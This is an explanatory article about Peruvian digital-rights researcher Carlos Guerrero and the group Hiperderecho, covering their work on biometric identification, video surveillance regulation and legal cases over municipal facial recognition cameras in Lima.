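# Carlos Guerrero and Hiperderecho on facial recognition and video surveillance in Peru

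## Biometric identification in Peru and Guerrero's study of 2018

Carlos Guerrero Argote is a Peruvian specialist in digital rights and a former director of public policy at Hiperderecho, a non-profit association in Lima founded in 2013. Hiperderecho does research and takes part in policy debates on privacy, freedom of expression, copyright, cybersecurity and computer crime. Guerrero wrote for its blog and its longer publications. His blog posts include "Celulares, policías y ladrones" (Mobile phones, police and thieves), from July 2016, and one from 2017 in which he warned that an official online survey of LGBTI people put everyone at risk.

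In June 2018 Hiperderecho published its first study of biometric identification in Peru, *Identidad Biométrica en Perú* (Guerrero and Borgioli, 2018). Biometric data are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as fingerprints or facial features, that are used to recognise a person. Guerrero and Borgioli describe who held such data in Peru, who used them and under what rules. They mostly discuss fingerprints, but the study is also relevant to facial recognition because the registry that holds the fingerprints also holds a frontal photograph of nearly every Peruvian.

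### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces. In the first step, detection, the program scans a picture or video frame for regions that look like a face and marks where they are. It then usually rotates and rescales each face so that the eyes fall in standard positions, because a tilted or distant face would otherwise give different measurements.

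Next, a neural network converts the face into a template, a list of numbers often several hundred long. Engineers train the network on many labelled photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of a nose.

To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their templates. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match. Raising the threshold means the system accepts fewer strangers by mistake but rejects more genuine matches, for instance when the light is poor or the stored photograph is old.

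Biometric systems can perform verification or identification. Verification is a one-to-one check of whether a person is who they say they are, while identification is a one-to-many search for who a person is. People normally know when they are being verified, because they have to present a card number and then a finger or a face. A camera can identify people without their knowledge.

A search of many records is also more likely to produce a false match than verification is. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. Verification makes a single comparison, so a random impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted. A search of 30 million records makes 30 million comparisons and produces about 30 false matches on average. If *f* is the rate of false matches and *N* the number of stored faces, the chance of at least one false match is roughly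 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. Even with a list of only 500 wanted people, a camera that checks 100,000 passers-by a day would raise about 50 false alarms daily at the same error rate.

RENIEC, Peru's national identity registry, uses verification in its official phone apps. According to Crónica Viva's *Reniec actualiza las apps DNI BioFacial 3.0 e ID Perú* (2026), the apps compare the user's face with the registry's database before letting the user renew a card or change an address. Work on such checks had begun by the time of Guerrero and Borgioli's study. Ruiz Castillo (2018), in *Implementación de la aplicación “RENIEC Móvil Facial” utilizando autenticación biométrica facial*, described building a RENIEC app of this kind for a software engineering degree in Lima.

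### What the study set out to do

Privacy International, a British organisation that campaigns against surveillance, funded the research between November 2017 and May 2018. Guerrero and Borgioli noted that there were few studies of the subject in Peru and that most were RENIEC's own accounts of its operations and results. They wanted a more neutral picture, and chose what they call an exclusively descriptive method. They read legislation, operating manuals, studies of the Peruvian state, press cuttings and opinion columns. They also requested information from public bodies, and used existing reports on Argentina and Chile to judge whether Peruvian practice was unusual.

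This method is good for finding out who has access to a database and what the rules are. It cannot show how often a fingerprint reader fails or whether a law that requires fingerprints reduces crime, and the study did not measure either.

### RENIEC and its customers

Peru had collected biometric data for decades before it had a central registry. The military register, official from 1912, recorded height, weight and "race". The electoral booklet of 1931 carried a fingerprint, which officials could compare by eye at the polling station. At first only literate men aged 21 or over could hold the booklet. Local governments made and distributed the booklets, though most lacked the means to do it properly. In the 1990s a large part of the population still had no identity documents.

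The Constitution of 1993 provided for a single registry, and RENIEC was created in 1995 as an autonomous body, answerable to no branch of government. It merged the existing registers, replaced manual fingerprint comparison with an automated system, and introduced the national identity card. Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* dates the card to 1997 and its electronic version to 2013. Gestión's *DNI digital* (2026) reported in August 2026 that a digital card would have the same legal value as the physical one. RENIEC presented the digital card in November, and Rocca (2026), in *El nuevo DNI digital de Reniec y cómo mantener a buen recaudo*, discussed how well it protects personal data.

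Coverage grew very fast. Guerrero and Borgioli, citing a RENIEC document, report that it rose from 59% of the population in 2005 to almost 99%, or about 30 million people, in 2011. The 2011 figure may be a little high. *Ciudadano Digital* (2018), a presentation by Jorge Yrivarren, then head of RENIEC, gives survey figures of 95.4% for 2011, 98.8% for 2014 and 99.3% for 2017, though the two series may measure different things. According to both, Peru had almost solved a serious documentation problem within a couple of decades.

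Because RENIEC had nearly everyone on file, it could offer identity checks to public bodies and companies. Each user signed an agreement, bought a fingerprint reader that met RENIEC's specifications, and sent each print to RENIEC for comparison. Public users included ministries, regional governments, the armed forces, the police and embassies, and they paid nothing. Private users paid a fee for each verification, which Guerrero and Borgioli give as "0.50 centavos de dólar", presumably meaning fifty US cents.

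Banks and other lenders bought the service voluntarily. Notaries had to use it for certain acts, and from 2017 mobile phone companies had to take a customer's fingerprint before selling or changing a line. To apply, a properly constituted company only had to explain why it needed the service and supply its corporate papers. The model agreement forbids customers to store, pass on or sell what they receive, sets a penalty of 300 tax units (a reference amount for calculating fines and taxes), and leaves enforcement to selective inspections by RENIEC.

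The budget law for 2018 made the checks free for private users too, to contribute to public safety. In February 2018, RENIEC (2018) sent Congress a bill to repeal the provision and complained of 12 million soles in lost income. The budget committee voted unanimously for repeal on 5 June, as Guerrero and Borgioli were finishing their text.

The police are a partial exception to this. They run their own fingerprint system, which compares RENIEC data with police files on repeat offenders. Guerrero and Borgioli thought it worked badly and had a limited legal basis.

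### The photograph leak of April 2018

During the research, Hiperderecho found that a flaw in a web application called Padrón Nominal let anyone obtain any Peruvian's identity-card photograph. RENIEC had built the application for the Ministry of Health so that clinics could look up children's medical histories. One of its web addresses was open to the public and contained an identity number, and changing that number brought up another person's photograph.

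RENIEC assigns identity numbers in sequence, which made the problem worse because a short script could have counted through them and collected the photographs. Guerrero and Borgioli say that somebody could have downloaded all or part of the database of millions of photographs. They do not say that anyone did, and they could not establish how many days the address had been open.

Hiperderecho reported the fault to PeCERT, the government's computer emergency team. In less than 48 hours, the authorities blocked the application and then reopened it only to the internet addresses of health centres that used it. Hiperderecho received no information about any further correction.

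Guerrero and Borgioli treat the incident as a leak of photographs, and state separately that they knew of no case in which anyone had compromised RENIEC's biometric data. That distinction is defensible for a system that uses fingerprints. It is much weaker for facial recognition, because anyone with a clear frontal photograph and ordinary software can compute a biometric template from it. People also can't replace their faces after a leak the way they would replace a password.

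Hiperderecho's *Carta a ONPE sobre Vulnerabilidad* (2018) warned the national elections office of nearly the same fault as RENIEC's in the registration form for a programming contest. Entering the identity number of any of more than 23 million adults on the electoral roll returned that person's name, age, date of birth and sex. An identical form from the previous year had the same weakness. The data protection authority, the office in the Ministry of Justice that enforces Peru's privacy law, examined the case. Its resolution, DGTAIPD (2019), records that the form gave access to the data without users having to defeat a security measure.

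Leaked data can also do harm much later. In 2020 thieves posed as beneficiaries of a pandemic aid payment and collected their money. Privacy International's *Peru* says the thieves probably bought the personal details on a black market for data leaked from RENIEC.

### Where the authors located the danger

Guerrero and Borgioli began with the hypothesis that biometrics threatened rights in Peru because of how the country had built its system, but they reached a different conclusion. RENIEC's own work seemed to them, "at least in theory", to respect international privacy standards and to be clearly aimed at giving citizens access to services. They credited it with a coherent system and one of the region's lowest shares of undocumented people, 1.1% in 2016 according to its head. Two of its departments had quality management certificates. Argentina compared poorly, with several bodies running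 separate systems that seldom worked together.

Guerrero's 2018 study concluded that the danger came from newer measures. Between 2015 and 2017 the state issued more than ten laws against crime, which among other things raised sentences, gave access to suspects' location data, required cameras in businesses open to the public, and made phone buyers give their fingerprints. The study describes these measures as popular with voters but lacking a strong technical basis. It objects that the fingerprint rule for phone buyers did nothing for the identification system and existed only to help prosecute extortion. It cites Guerrero's 2016 post for the view that the state had already tried several strategies against extortion without much success.

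A supporter of the phone rule could reply that the check at the counter is a one-to-one verification of the kind banks already use, that the customer knows about it, and that a line with a known owner should be harder to use for anonymous threats. A descriptive study could not settle whether the rule works in practice. Guerrero's study does show that a database created to document people had become a tool for policing, and that nobody was obliged to justify the change.

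The cameras worried Guerrero and Borgioli for a similar reason. The cameras' official purpose was to let investigators review recordings after a crime. Guerrero and Borgioli predicted that the next step would be live biometric identification, though nobody had said so directly. They thought RENIEC's system looked robust enough to support it, even though RENIEC had never planned such a use. They pointed to Colombia, where a proposal for biometric cameras in Bogotá's TransMilenio bus network had already caused alarm.

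This was a good forecast of where policy would go, and live camera systems did follow. The technical step is looser than it sounds. Even a robust fingerprint system cannot recognise someone walking past a camera. Live identification requires photographs, and the police or a municipality would need either access to the existing ones or a collection of their own.

The study's first conclusion is that Peru's centralised system creates a single point of failure. If an attack, a natural disaster or political capture stopped RENIEC from operating or made its records unreliable, everything that depends on it would fail too. A single weakness could also open the whole database, and the study cites South Korea, where an attack exposed the data of nearly the entire population. It suggests separate databases that can communicate but are independent by design. It does not work out the drawbacks of this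 change, which is a gap because it also gives centralisation much of the credit for Peru's coverage.

The two parts of the argument are more closely connected than Guerrero's study suggests. The new actors may have supplied the motive for using the national database in crime laws, but this was easy to do because RENIEC had designed it as a single database.

Outside users were another weak point. RENIEC's security standards did not extend to the private companies that sent it queries, and the authors doubted that its good practice carried over to its dealings with other state bodies. A 2025 case involving the Interior Ministry supports that doubt. According to the Congreso de la República's *Caso MININTER*, the ministry at one point proposed making 30 million queries a month, and abnormal use of its access came to light that February and March. RENIEC (2025) listed the ministry applications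 that had been using the service, including a register of football supporters, digital mail desks, a recruitment system and the ministry's intranet. One level of the service returned a person's photograph and home address. RENIEC cut the ministry's service, and La Cámara, the magazine of Lima's chamber of commerce, reported that RENIEC also reduced the data its customers could see.

Guerrero and Borgioli found no one, public or private, who consistently monitored biometric policy. The data protection authority and the ombudsman could have done so, but the researchers knew of no public statement from either on the subject. Companies complained when a rule cost them money. Civil society groups, including human rights organisations, did not understand the technology well enough to have much influence. Guerrero and Borgioli proposed that consumer associations get involved too, since so many of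 the biometric checks took place at shop counters.

They wrote that it "seems naive" to think Peru could return to non-biometric identification. They considered it feasible to limit the existing biometric systems to specific functions that serve people's welfare, and to keep them from contributing to a surveillance state. They also called for an independent security audit and for research into how the privacy law applies when state bodies share data.

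### The security exemption

That law, the Data Protection Law (Law 29733 of 2011), classes biometric data as sensitive, which gives it the highest level of protection. Guerrero and Borgioli read it as binding private companies without exception. A bank or phone company that records fingerprints must keep them secure, tell people how it uses them, and let people see, correct or delete their data and object to its use.

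Public bodies must also comply with the data protection law, but it does not apply to data in public databases where the processing is necessary for the strict fulfilment of a body's legal powers, for national defence, for public security, or for investigating and punishing crime. In those situations a public body can process fingerprints or faces without consent. Guerrero found little official material on how far these exceptions extend. The best available source was a November 2017 opinion in which the data protection authority held that public bodies must in principle meet the same standards as everyone else, including security measures, and can face penalties if they do not.

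The new uses of biometrics that worried them were nearly all justified by public security, which is one of the purposes the law exempts. Legal protection was therefore weakest where they expected biometrics to spread. The words "necessary" and "strict" leave room to challenge a system that goes further than its purpose requires, but somebody has to bring the challenge and somebody else must have the authority to decide it.

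The clause is also ambiguous in a way that affects RENIEC. It could cover only legal powers related to defence, security and crime, or any power that the law gives to any public body. Guerrero pursued the question in a later study, *Identidad Digital en Perú* (Guerrero Argote, 2020), which he wrote alone, again with Privacy International's support. He quoted the clause and concluded that it left RENIEC largely untouched. Yrivarren, by then RENIEC's former head, went further in an interview. He said that his team had secured exceptions to consent while the state was debating the law, and took this to mean that RENIEC did not have to obey the law. Guerrero had only written notes of the interview, and left open whether Yrivarren meant consent alone or also people's right to see and correct their data.

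The 2020 study is more critical of RENIEC than its predecessor, and its subtitle describes the registry as a Leviathan. A companion report, Huaranga Junco's *Análisis de la plataforma e infraestructura de Identidad Digital de RENIEC* (2020), covered the technical side, while Guerrero Argote looked for legal limits and found few that had been effective. RENIEC had adopted biometrics and facial recognition without asking permission or issuing rules to authorise them. Its founding law of 1995 mentions a frontal photograph, a print of the right index finger and the use of automated techniques, but also requires RENIEC to protect privacy. A 1998 regulation extended fingerprinting from one finger to all ten. In 2014, RENIEC proposed basing identity numbers on a genetic analysis of blood, in a bill that was unsuccessful.

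Guerrero then assessed the system with a questionnaire from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. The system got a middling result and did worst on accountability. Citizens could look up who had consulted their records only if they had the electronic card, special software and their own fingerprint reader. Guerrero answered that no independent regulator supervised the system, and that Peru had no procedure for deciding whether a new purpose for it was legitimate.

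## The 2019 camera rules and the La Victoria case

In 2018, Guerrero and Borgioli listed compulsory cameras among the crime measures that worried them. Two laws account for most of those cameras. Law 30120, from 2013, lets the authorities use recordings from cameras on building exteriors when someone suspects a crime. Legislative Decree 1218, from 2015, covers cameras on public property, in passenger transport, and in businesses open to the public with room for 50 or more people. Other laws cover stadiums and banks.

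The Interior Ministry published a draft of the regulation that would set out the details, the *Reglamento del uso de las cámaras de video vigilancia* (2018), for comment in April 2018. The government approved the final text two years later, and the official gazette, El Peruano (2020), printed it on 24 April 2020.

Under that regulation, whoever administers public property, including streets, parks, hospitals, schools and cemeteries, must install cameras. Bus companies must at least record passengers getting on and off. Larger businesses "may" install cameras, although another article makes their owners responsible for putting the systems in place. If a recording shows signs of an offence, its owner has 24 hours to hand it to the police or prosecutors. Other recordings must be kept for at least 45 days. Cameras may not film the inside of homes, toilets or changing rooms without a court order.

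Cameras on public property must also meet technical standards. They must send live images without interruption, be able to connect to a national video centre run by the Interior Ministry, and be placed where they can identify people and number plates. The ministry must publish each camera's make, location and owner as open data. Many of these duties, including the standards and the register of cameras, would take effect only under a later plan, which the ministry had 90 working days to write.

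The regulation does not mention facial recognition, but it requires most of the equipment for it. Cameras that give a sharp live picture of identifiable people are the hard part to install across a city, and a municipality that already had them would need only the software and a set of stored faces. It could add both without breaching any of the technical standards, but nothing in the regulation authorises this.

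### The letter of September 2019

While the camera regulation was still a draft, the data protection authority was writing a directive on how anyone who runs cameras should handle the images, and it opened the text to comment in August 2019. Miguel Morachimo, then executive director of Hiperderecho, and Guerrero replied on 5 September with a four-page letter, Hiperderecho's *Comentarios al Proyecto de Directiva para el Tratamiento de Datos Personales* (2019). They welcomed the directive because they expected the number of cameras to grow exponentially as the security laws took effect. They also asked for four changes.

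Morachimo and Guerrero began with proportionality. Murillo Chávez (2019), in a law article on video surveillance in Peru, explains that a court applying this principle asks whether an intrusion on a right can achieve a legitimate aim, whether a less intrusive measure would work equally well, and whether the benefits make up for what people lose. The draft directive named the principle but did not develop it. Morachimo and Guerrero wanted a reference table that described cameras by size, functions, level of detail and technology, and indicated which ones were proportionate for general security, for schools and for supervising employees. They were content for the table to be guidance only.

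They cared because one part of the state was about to set minimum capabilities for cameras, while nobody was setting an upper limit. The draft camera regulation required high-definition images that showed faces clearly. In shopping centres and on public property, it also required dome cameras that could zoom and turn through 360 degrees. Buses would carry fixed cameras with night vision and a microphone.

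A table would only partly solve this, because the same dome camera is far more intrusive outside a clinic than over a road junction, and a lot depends on who watches the footage. Still, few shopkeepers will work through a three-part constitutional test before buying a camera, so a rough guide would have been better than the word "proportionate" alone.

The draft allowed recordings to be kept for up to 60 days, and Morachimo and Guerrero asked for 30. They found no reason for the longer period in the draft's preamble. Security laws already required camera owners to report possible offences immediately, and employers ought to investigate suspected misconduct promptly. Once somebody reported an incident, the owner could lawfully keep the relevant footage for longer. The draft already set 30 days for schools, and the draft camera regulation used the same figure.

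Morachimo and Guerrero also argued that keeping sixty days of video would raise costs. Owners would need more storage and better equipment, and for a longer period they would have to answer requests from people who wanted to see or delete their images. Large companies could afford this, but small businesses might not be able to, and some of them needed cameras to get an operating licence. The two warned that the rule could strengthen the case for treating compulsory cameras as a "bureaucratic barrier", a term in Peruvian law for official requirements that unduly obstruct business.

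The cost argument is flawed. They wrote of "obliging" owners to keep everything for 60 days, but the passage they quoted set that as a maximum, so a shop worried about storage could have deleted its recordings after a week. The security argument is better, but it is weak when a victim comes forward after five weeks, because the footage is gone and nobody had a reason to save it.

They asked for separate rules on drones that would also cover helicopters and balloons. They did not think a few lines in a directive on cameras would be enough, because drones raise questions about personal data that go beyond video surveillance.

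They discussed facial recognition last. An ordinary camera records whoever passes, they explained, while one with facial recognition can also single out a person by comparing the face with an internal list, such as earlier visitors or "persons of interest", or with an outside database. This could produce records of people's movements around the city and the establishments they visit often, and could be used to monitor marches and protests. They asked the authority to apply the principles of legality, proportionality and risk minimisation strictly. They also said that before municipalities or the police used the technology indiscriminately, somebody should examine whether it worked and was necessary, and how those bodies would protect the data.

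They did not ask for a ban or a moratorium (a suspension until stated conditions are met). They also gave no example of a Peruvian authority that had tracked a protester this way. The danger was still in the future, as in the 2018 study, but the request now concerned cameras that districts were starting to install.

### What the authority adopted

Eduardo Luna Cervantes, the official they had addressed the letter to, approved the final directive on 10 January 2020. In the same order (El Peruano, *Resolución 02-2020-JUS/DGTAIPD*, 2020), he told the ministry to publish a document answering the comments it had received.

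The retention request failed. According to the law firm PRCP's *New regulation on processing of personal data through video surveillance systems*, the directive allows storage for up to 60 working days, or about twelve weeks, unless sector-specific rules differ. Owners then have two working days to destroy the recordings. The limit for schools is 30 working days. Employers can keep footage of alleged misconduct or an accident for 120 days, and longer with a good reason.

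The same directive still covers drones, which need qualified operators and are subject to its general provisions. PRCP mentions no table of proportionate cameras and no special test for facial recognition. A law firm's note to clients can leave things out, so these absences are weaker evidence than the explicit figures on storage, but it would have been odd to omit a specific rule on facial recognition.

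The directive covers some facial recognition. DEVIDA, the state commission on drug policy, quoted the directive's scope in its *Resolución de Gerencia General* (2020) when it approved its own camera protocol. As quoted there, the directive covers recording, transmission, storage and any other processing that gives access to personal data. Running faces through recognition software fits that description, so the general duty to avoid excessive monitoring would apply. However, the directive doesn't cover processing that the Data Protection Law excludes, so the law's security exemption also limits the directive.

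Three months later, the camera regulation moved further from what Hiperderecho had wanted. The 2018 draft had required owners to delete unclaimed footage after 30 days, but the final text required them to keep it for at least 45. The 30-day maximum in the letter would now have been unlawful for cameras covered by the regulation. The argument about storage costs also became a good one, because owners now had to store footage.

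### Requests for information

In November 2019 the international digital rights organisation Access Now reported in *Cámaras con reconocimiento facial en Lima* that three Lima districts had begun to install cameras with facial recognition without consulting residents or giving them much information. Access Now and Hiperderecho therefore filed requests under Peru's transparency law.

A similar request led to a dispute with another district, San Isidro. On 15 October 2020 Dilmar Villena Fernández Baca asked the municipality for the locations and technical specifications of its cameras and automatic number-plate readers, and for the contracts, memos and reports about installing them. Villena applied in his own name. Hiperderecho (2023) later identified him as its executive director in a complaint against the municipality of Lima.

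San Isidro refused within two weeks. It cited the articles of the transparency law on reserved and confidential information, without saying which exception applied. Villena appealed to the transparency tribunal, which hears appeals when Peruvian public entities refuse requests for information. He argued that the municipality had given no real reasons, and that the rules on cameras made data about the cameras open by default. San Isidro then added that it had no documents matching the request.

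The Tribunal de Transparencia y Acceso a la Información Pública ruled for Villena on 30 December in *Resolución N° 010310262020* (2020). It held that the same document could not be both reserved and confidential, and that San Isidro had to prove that an exception applied rather than just cite the law. It reasoned that the cameras' location was not a secret because anyone could see them in the street, and that the specifications belonged to the purchasing file, which was public. The tribunal ordered San Isidro to hand over the information and gave it five working days to show that it had complied.

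Villena had not asked about facial recognition by name, but the ruling still matters for it because residents would learn from specifications and contracts that a camera can recognise faces. The ruling is less helpful to somebody who wants the recordings. In the Tribunal de Transparencia y Acceso a la Información Pública's *Resolución N° 001575-2023-JUS/TTAIP* (2023), an applicant seeking footage from a street in La Victoria relied on the San Isidro decision and its point about visible cameras. Although a street camera is visible to everyone, its recordings can show identifiable people who have an interest in keeping the footage private.

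### The complaint against La Victoria

La Victoria is a busy commercial district next to Lima's historic centre. On 16 October 2020, the day after Villena's requests to San Isidro, the data protection authority received a complaint that La Victoria's municipality was breaking the Data Protection Law. The fullest record of the case is the decision on the final appeal, the Ministerio de Justicia y Derechos Humanos' *Resolución Directoral N.º 103-2024-JUS/DGTAIPD* (2024).

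The published copy hides the complainant's name and refers only to a "señor". According to Power Law Africa's legal note *Peru: Municipality sanctioned for illegitimate use of personal data in video surveillance system*, Access Now and Hiperderecho brought the complaint, alleging that the district's facial recognition cameras processed biometric data unlawfully. Both accounts can be true if one man signed on behalf of the organisations.

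Power Law Africa gives the date as 2019, but the official decision gives a later one. The decision is more reliable here because it includes an exact day and a registration number. The 2019 date probably comes from the information requests that the same two organisations made in November of that year.

In February 2021 the authority asked the municipality how many cameras it had, which platform ran them and whether it had facial recognition software. It asked more questions in April and scheduled a remote inspection for the 12th, which it moved to the 16th when the municipality asked for more time. An analyst's report of 30 April concluded that La Victoria was not processing personal data through cameras with facial recognition, and that it lacked documented procedures for controlling who could use its camera system.

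Only the lack of procedures led to a penalty. The regulation under the Data Protection Law requires written procedures for any computer system that holds personal data. They must cover how people get accounts and prove their identity (access management), what each account permits, such as watching live pictures or exporting recordings (privileges), and how the operator periodically checks that people still need their privileges. Without these procedures, an employee who has changed jobs might still be able to look up footage, and nobody would be responsible for checking.

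The municipality produced some of the paperwork during the case. Ten days after the inspection, it approved a protocol for camera operators that defined administrator, intermediate and basic users but did not explain who assigned those profiles or how. It later submitted rules on computer equipment that covered user names and passwords. The authority accepted these as proof of access management and reduced the base amount of the fine by 15%. The approved rules allowed five-character passwords, so the authority was apparently checking whether a procedure existed more than whether it was adequate.

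In July 2022 the authority fined La Victoria 1.84 tax units for a minor infringement. At that year's value of 4,600 soles per unit, the fine came to 8,464 soles, or a little over 2,000 US dollars. Fines under the law run from 0.5 to 100 units, according to Murillo Chávez, so this one was near the minimum. The authority also ordered the municipality to write the missing procedures, and Power Law Africa reports that it had 55 working days to do so.

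### The municipality's defence

La Victoria appealed in August 2022. It said only staff of its monitoring centre could access the images, each with a user name and password from the technology department, which withdrew the account when somebody left. The centre kept recordings for 31 days and gave them only to police or prosecutors who asked in writing. The municipality said the cameras helped it follow patterns of crime, plan joint patrols and find gangs, and argued that it had therefore committed no infringement.

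This is a reasonable description of how a careful office might work, but it did not answer the charge. The authority had faulted the municipality for lacking a written procedure for deciding what each user could do and a written schedule for reviewing it, not for letting strangers in. DEVIDA had approved a protocol for its own cameras in November 2020, months before the inspection, so at least one other public body had taken the directive's requirements on user profiles and privilege management seriously.

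The 31-day figure is almost exactly the limit that Morachimo and Guerrero had proposed, but it is shorter than the 45 days that the camera regulation had required since April 2020. The appeal decision contains no comment on the difference.

The municipality also claimed that the case had rested on an unconstitutional directive, which it never identified, and that the authority should have refused to apply it. Luna Cervantes, who decided the appeal, replied that administrative bodies have no power to set rules aside as unconstitutional. The municipality insisted that the cameras were there to fight crime, but none of the arguments he records relied on the security exemption. The authority applied the ordinary security rules to a district's street cameras, and no one contested its power to do so.

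He rejected the appeal on 2 December 2024, more than four years after the complaint. The appeal alone took nearly 28 months, although the administrative procedure law quoted in his decision allows 30 days.

### Was there facial recognition in La Victoria?

The finding that the municipality did no facial recognition is hard to reconcile with two other documents in the same file. The first is the municipality's protocol for operators, whose stated purpose is to regulate the video surveillance and facial recognition cameras "existing" in the district. The municipality approved that text after the inspection, so it is very unlikely to be left over from an abandoned plan. The second is the order to write the missing procedures, which identifies the surveillance system as "Anyvision – 1.24.0".

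AnyVision, an Israeli company that renamed itself Oosto in 2021, was known for software that compares faces in live video with a watchlist and alerts an operator to a match. The software can also search recorded video for a particular face. The order almost certainly refers to this company's product, which would mean that La Victoria had a system built to identify people. In its appeal, the municipality described a different program, EZStation 3.0, which the Chinese camera maker Uniview supplies for viewing and managing ordinary surveillance cameras. The appeal decision names both programs but does not explain how they were related.

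Power Law Africa's account is the simplest way to reconcile all this. It reports that the investigators found the facial recognition software was "not currently in use", and that the authority recognised the system could be dangerous later. If so, the district owned facial recognition cameras and the software for them, but its staff did their daily work in EZStation. Power Law Africa goes too far, however, in adding that the municipality processed no personal information. According to the analyst's report, it did so through its surveillance cameras, and an image of an identifiable person is personal data.

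The inspection is decent evidence that the software was idle in April 2021, but weak evidence about whether it was used in the months before. It took place remotely, on a date agreed with the municipality, six months after the complaint and two months after the authority had first asked about facial recognition. The appeal decision mentions no search of the system's logs for past matches and no check for a stored watchlist.

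Because the inspectors did not see the software comparing faces, the authority did not have to consider whether a district may process sensitive data this way, or whether doing so is proportionate. The complaint about biometric surveillance ended in a fine for incomplete paperwork, and the municipality could keep the Anyvision system and comply with the order by writing procedures for it.

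## City-wide, police and transport systems from 2020 to 2026

La Victoria had cameras and recognition software, but the inspection never established whose faces the software was meant to look for. The police, unlike districts, have a collection of wanted people's photographs, so the larger projects tended to link other operators' cameras to the police.

### What the police asked for in 2014

The Interior Ministry had planned such a link before Guerrero and Borgioli began their study. In April 2014 it approved technical terms for adding facial recognition to the police fingerprint system. Under these terms, the system had to capture faces from video and let officers search with images from sources such as the cameras of the 105 emergency centre and the fleet of "smart" patrol cars. Izquierdo Carrasco (2020) quotes the terms in the footnotes of *La utilización policial de los sistemas de reconocimiento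 facial automático*, an article about a British court case.

The terms also called for a connection to RENIEC's facial recognition system. If a face matched nobody in the police files, the search would automatically continue in RENIEC's database. The connection became compulsory only if the ministry and RENIEC signed an agreement. According to Izquierdo Carrasco, Spanish data protection law would prevent police there from making systematic and routine use of identity-card photographs in this way.

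The terms came close to proposing the live identification that Guerrero and Borgioli later predicted. Izquierdo Carrasco treats them as evidence that the Peruvian police already have real-time facial recognition, but a specification shows only what the buyer wants. He did not know whether anyone had built the connection to RENIEC.

There is firmer evidence that police try to identify people in municipal recordings after a crime. Experts in the criminalistics directorate's facial recognition section do this work, but their results from 2017 to 2019 were poor, for reasons discussed below.

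### Miraflores and its gantries

Miraflores, a wealthy coastal district popular with tourists, announced the most complete live system. Its council voted unanimously in August 2020 for an agreement with the Interior Ministry on number-plate readers and "biometric recognition" cameras. In June 2022 the mayor, Luis Molina, presented the first of 19 gantries planned for the roads into the district. The municipality said the cameras would check plates and faces against the police database and trigger an alarm in both its own control room and the police's when a stolen vehicle or wanted person passed. It announced the official launch that December.

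In July 2023 a member of the public asked Miraflores for the name of the facial recognition software, the purchase contracts, the order to install it, any technical or legal opinions, the security protocols and audits, and details of the databases it searched. The municipality replied that it had never bought, installed or used such software, or considered whether it was feasible.

The applicant appealed and attached the municipality's own press releases. The Tribunal de Transparencia y Acceso a la Información Pública called the reply "at the very least inexact" in its *Resolución N° 002583-2023-JUS/TTAIP-PRIMERA SALA* (2023). It also criticised Miraflores for asking only its security departments, when the technology, purchasing and legal offices might have held relevant papers. On 8 September it ordered the municipality to hand over all six items or state categorically whether they existed.

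The ruling does not settle which account was true. Molina's term had ended in December 2022, and a new administration answered the request. The gantries may have read only number plates in practice, or the police may have owned the software, though that fits less well with an alarm in the district's own control room. Miraflores's press releases are good evidence of the agreement and the gantries, but they don't show that the system ever recognised a face.

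### The complaint against Lima

The Metropolitan Municipality of Lima, which governs the whole capital alongside the district councils, made a similar announcement on 23 June 2023, when the mayor, Rafael López Aliaga, posted a TikTok video showing surveillance cameras with facial recognition. Press reports described an artificial intelligence system connected to the city's cameras that would recognise the police's most wanted criminals. Hiperderecho filed a complaint, signed by Dilmar Villena, with the data protection authority on 4 July.

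The size of the system is uncertain. The figure of 4,300 cameras comes from the web address of a television report that Villena cited, but in his legal argument he refers to nine cameras with facial recognition. Both numbers could be correct if the city monitored 4,300 cameras in total and only nine could identify faces.

Villena's main evidence came from a law firm, Iriarte & Asociados, which had asked the city for the documents expected of such a project, including security protocols, software audits, contracts, feasibility reports, rules of use, and the registration of the database with the data protection authority. According to the firm, the city replied that it had none of them, only an "agreement of intent" that López Aliaga had signed with América Móvil Perú, the telecom company that trades as Claro.

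From this Villena built a series of claims under the Data Protection Law:

- The city had no written consent from the people on its list or from passers-by, and no law authorised it to process their biometric data without consent.
- It had not documented the purpose of the processing, and an announcement in the media was not enough.
- It had no security protocols, no procedure for deleting images and no rules on what operators could do.
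- It had not told people who would receive their data or how long it would keep them, and offered no clear way to see or correct them.
- It had not registered a database of faces, although the system needed one to work.

Villena took the missing paperwork to mean that the city was running a biometric system without any safeguards. It could also mean that the city hardly had a system, and that López Aliaga had filmed a demonstration by a company hoping for a contract. Villena acknowledged that he did not know which database the cameras searched or who had supplied it. The claim about consent holds either way, because even a demonstration on a public street would process the faces of people who had not agreed to it. The claims about retention and registration depend more on what the city had built.

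The obvious defence was public security, which the Data Protection Law partly exempts. Villena responded by quoting the authority, which had stated in September 2022 that municipalities may run surveillance cameras but may not, on their own account, use biometric data to identify people. The authority said only the police and prosecutors could do that, case by case, and later said that 11 of its advisory opinions supported this position. It had written earlier, in its published answers to comments on the camera directive, that facial recognition needs express written consent unless a legal rule provides otherwise.

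The authority does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. The La Victoria case took it more than four years.

Three weeks after Villena complained, another applicant asked the city how many cameras had facial recognition, what software they ran and which districts they were in. The applicant also asked how many cameras the city had bought since January and under what contracts. The city did not answer, and it sent the tribunal no defence when the applicant appealed. The Tribunal de Transparencia y Acceso a la Información Pública's *Resolución N° 003090-2023-JUS/TTAIP-SEGUNDA SALA* (2023), dated 5 September, ordered the city to release everything requested, with personal details crossed out, or to state clearly that the information did not exist.

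The tribunal added that the city could compile the camera numbers from its existing records, so the lack of a ready-made list was no excuse. But the applicant won because the city had not responded, and the tribunal made no finding about whether the cameras could recognise anyone. Hiperderecho later studied official secrecy about surveillance at length in *Vigilados en secreto* (León Pacheco, 2025).

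### Identifying protesters

In 2019, Morachimo and Guerrero warned that the technology could be used to monitor marches. After the mass protests of November 2020, activists began asking Hiperderecho how the police were watching them, and the organisation collected their testimonies and published a guide. Hiperderecho wrote in the guide that some of Lima's cameras reportedly had facial recognition, but there was no evidence that they ran it, let alone that anyone used it to follow activists. The only uses of facial recognition it could confirm were in RENIEC's identity apps.

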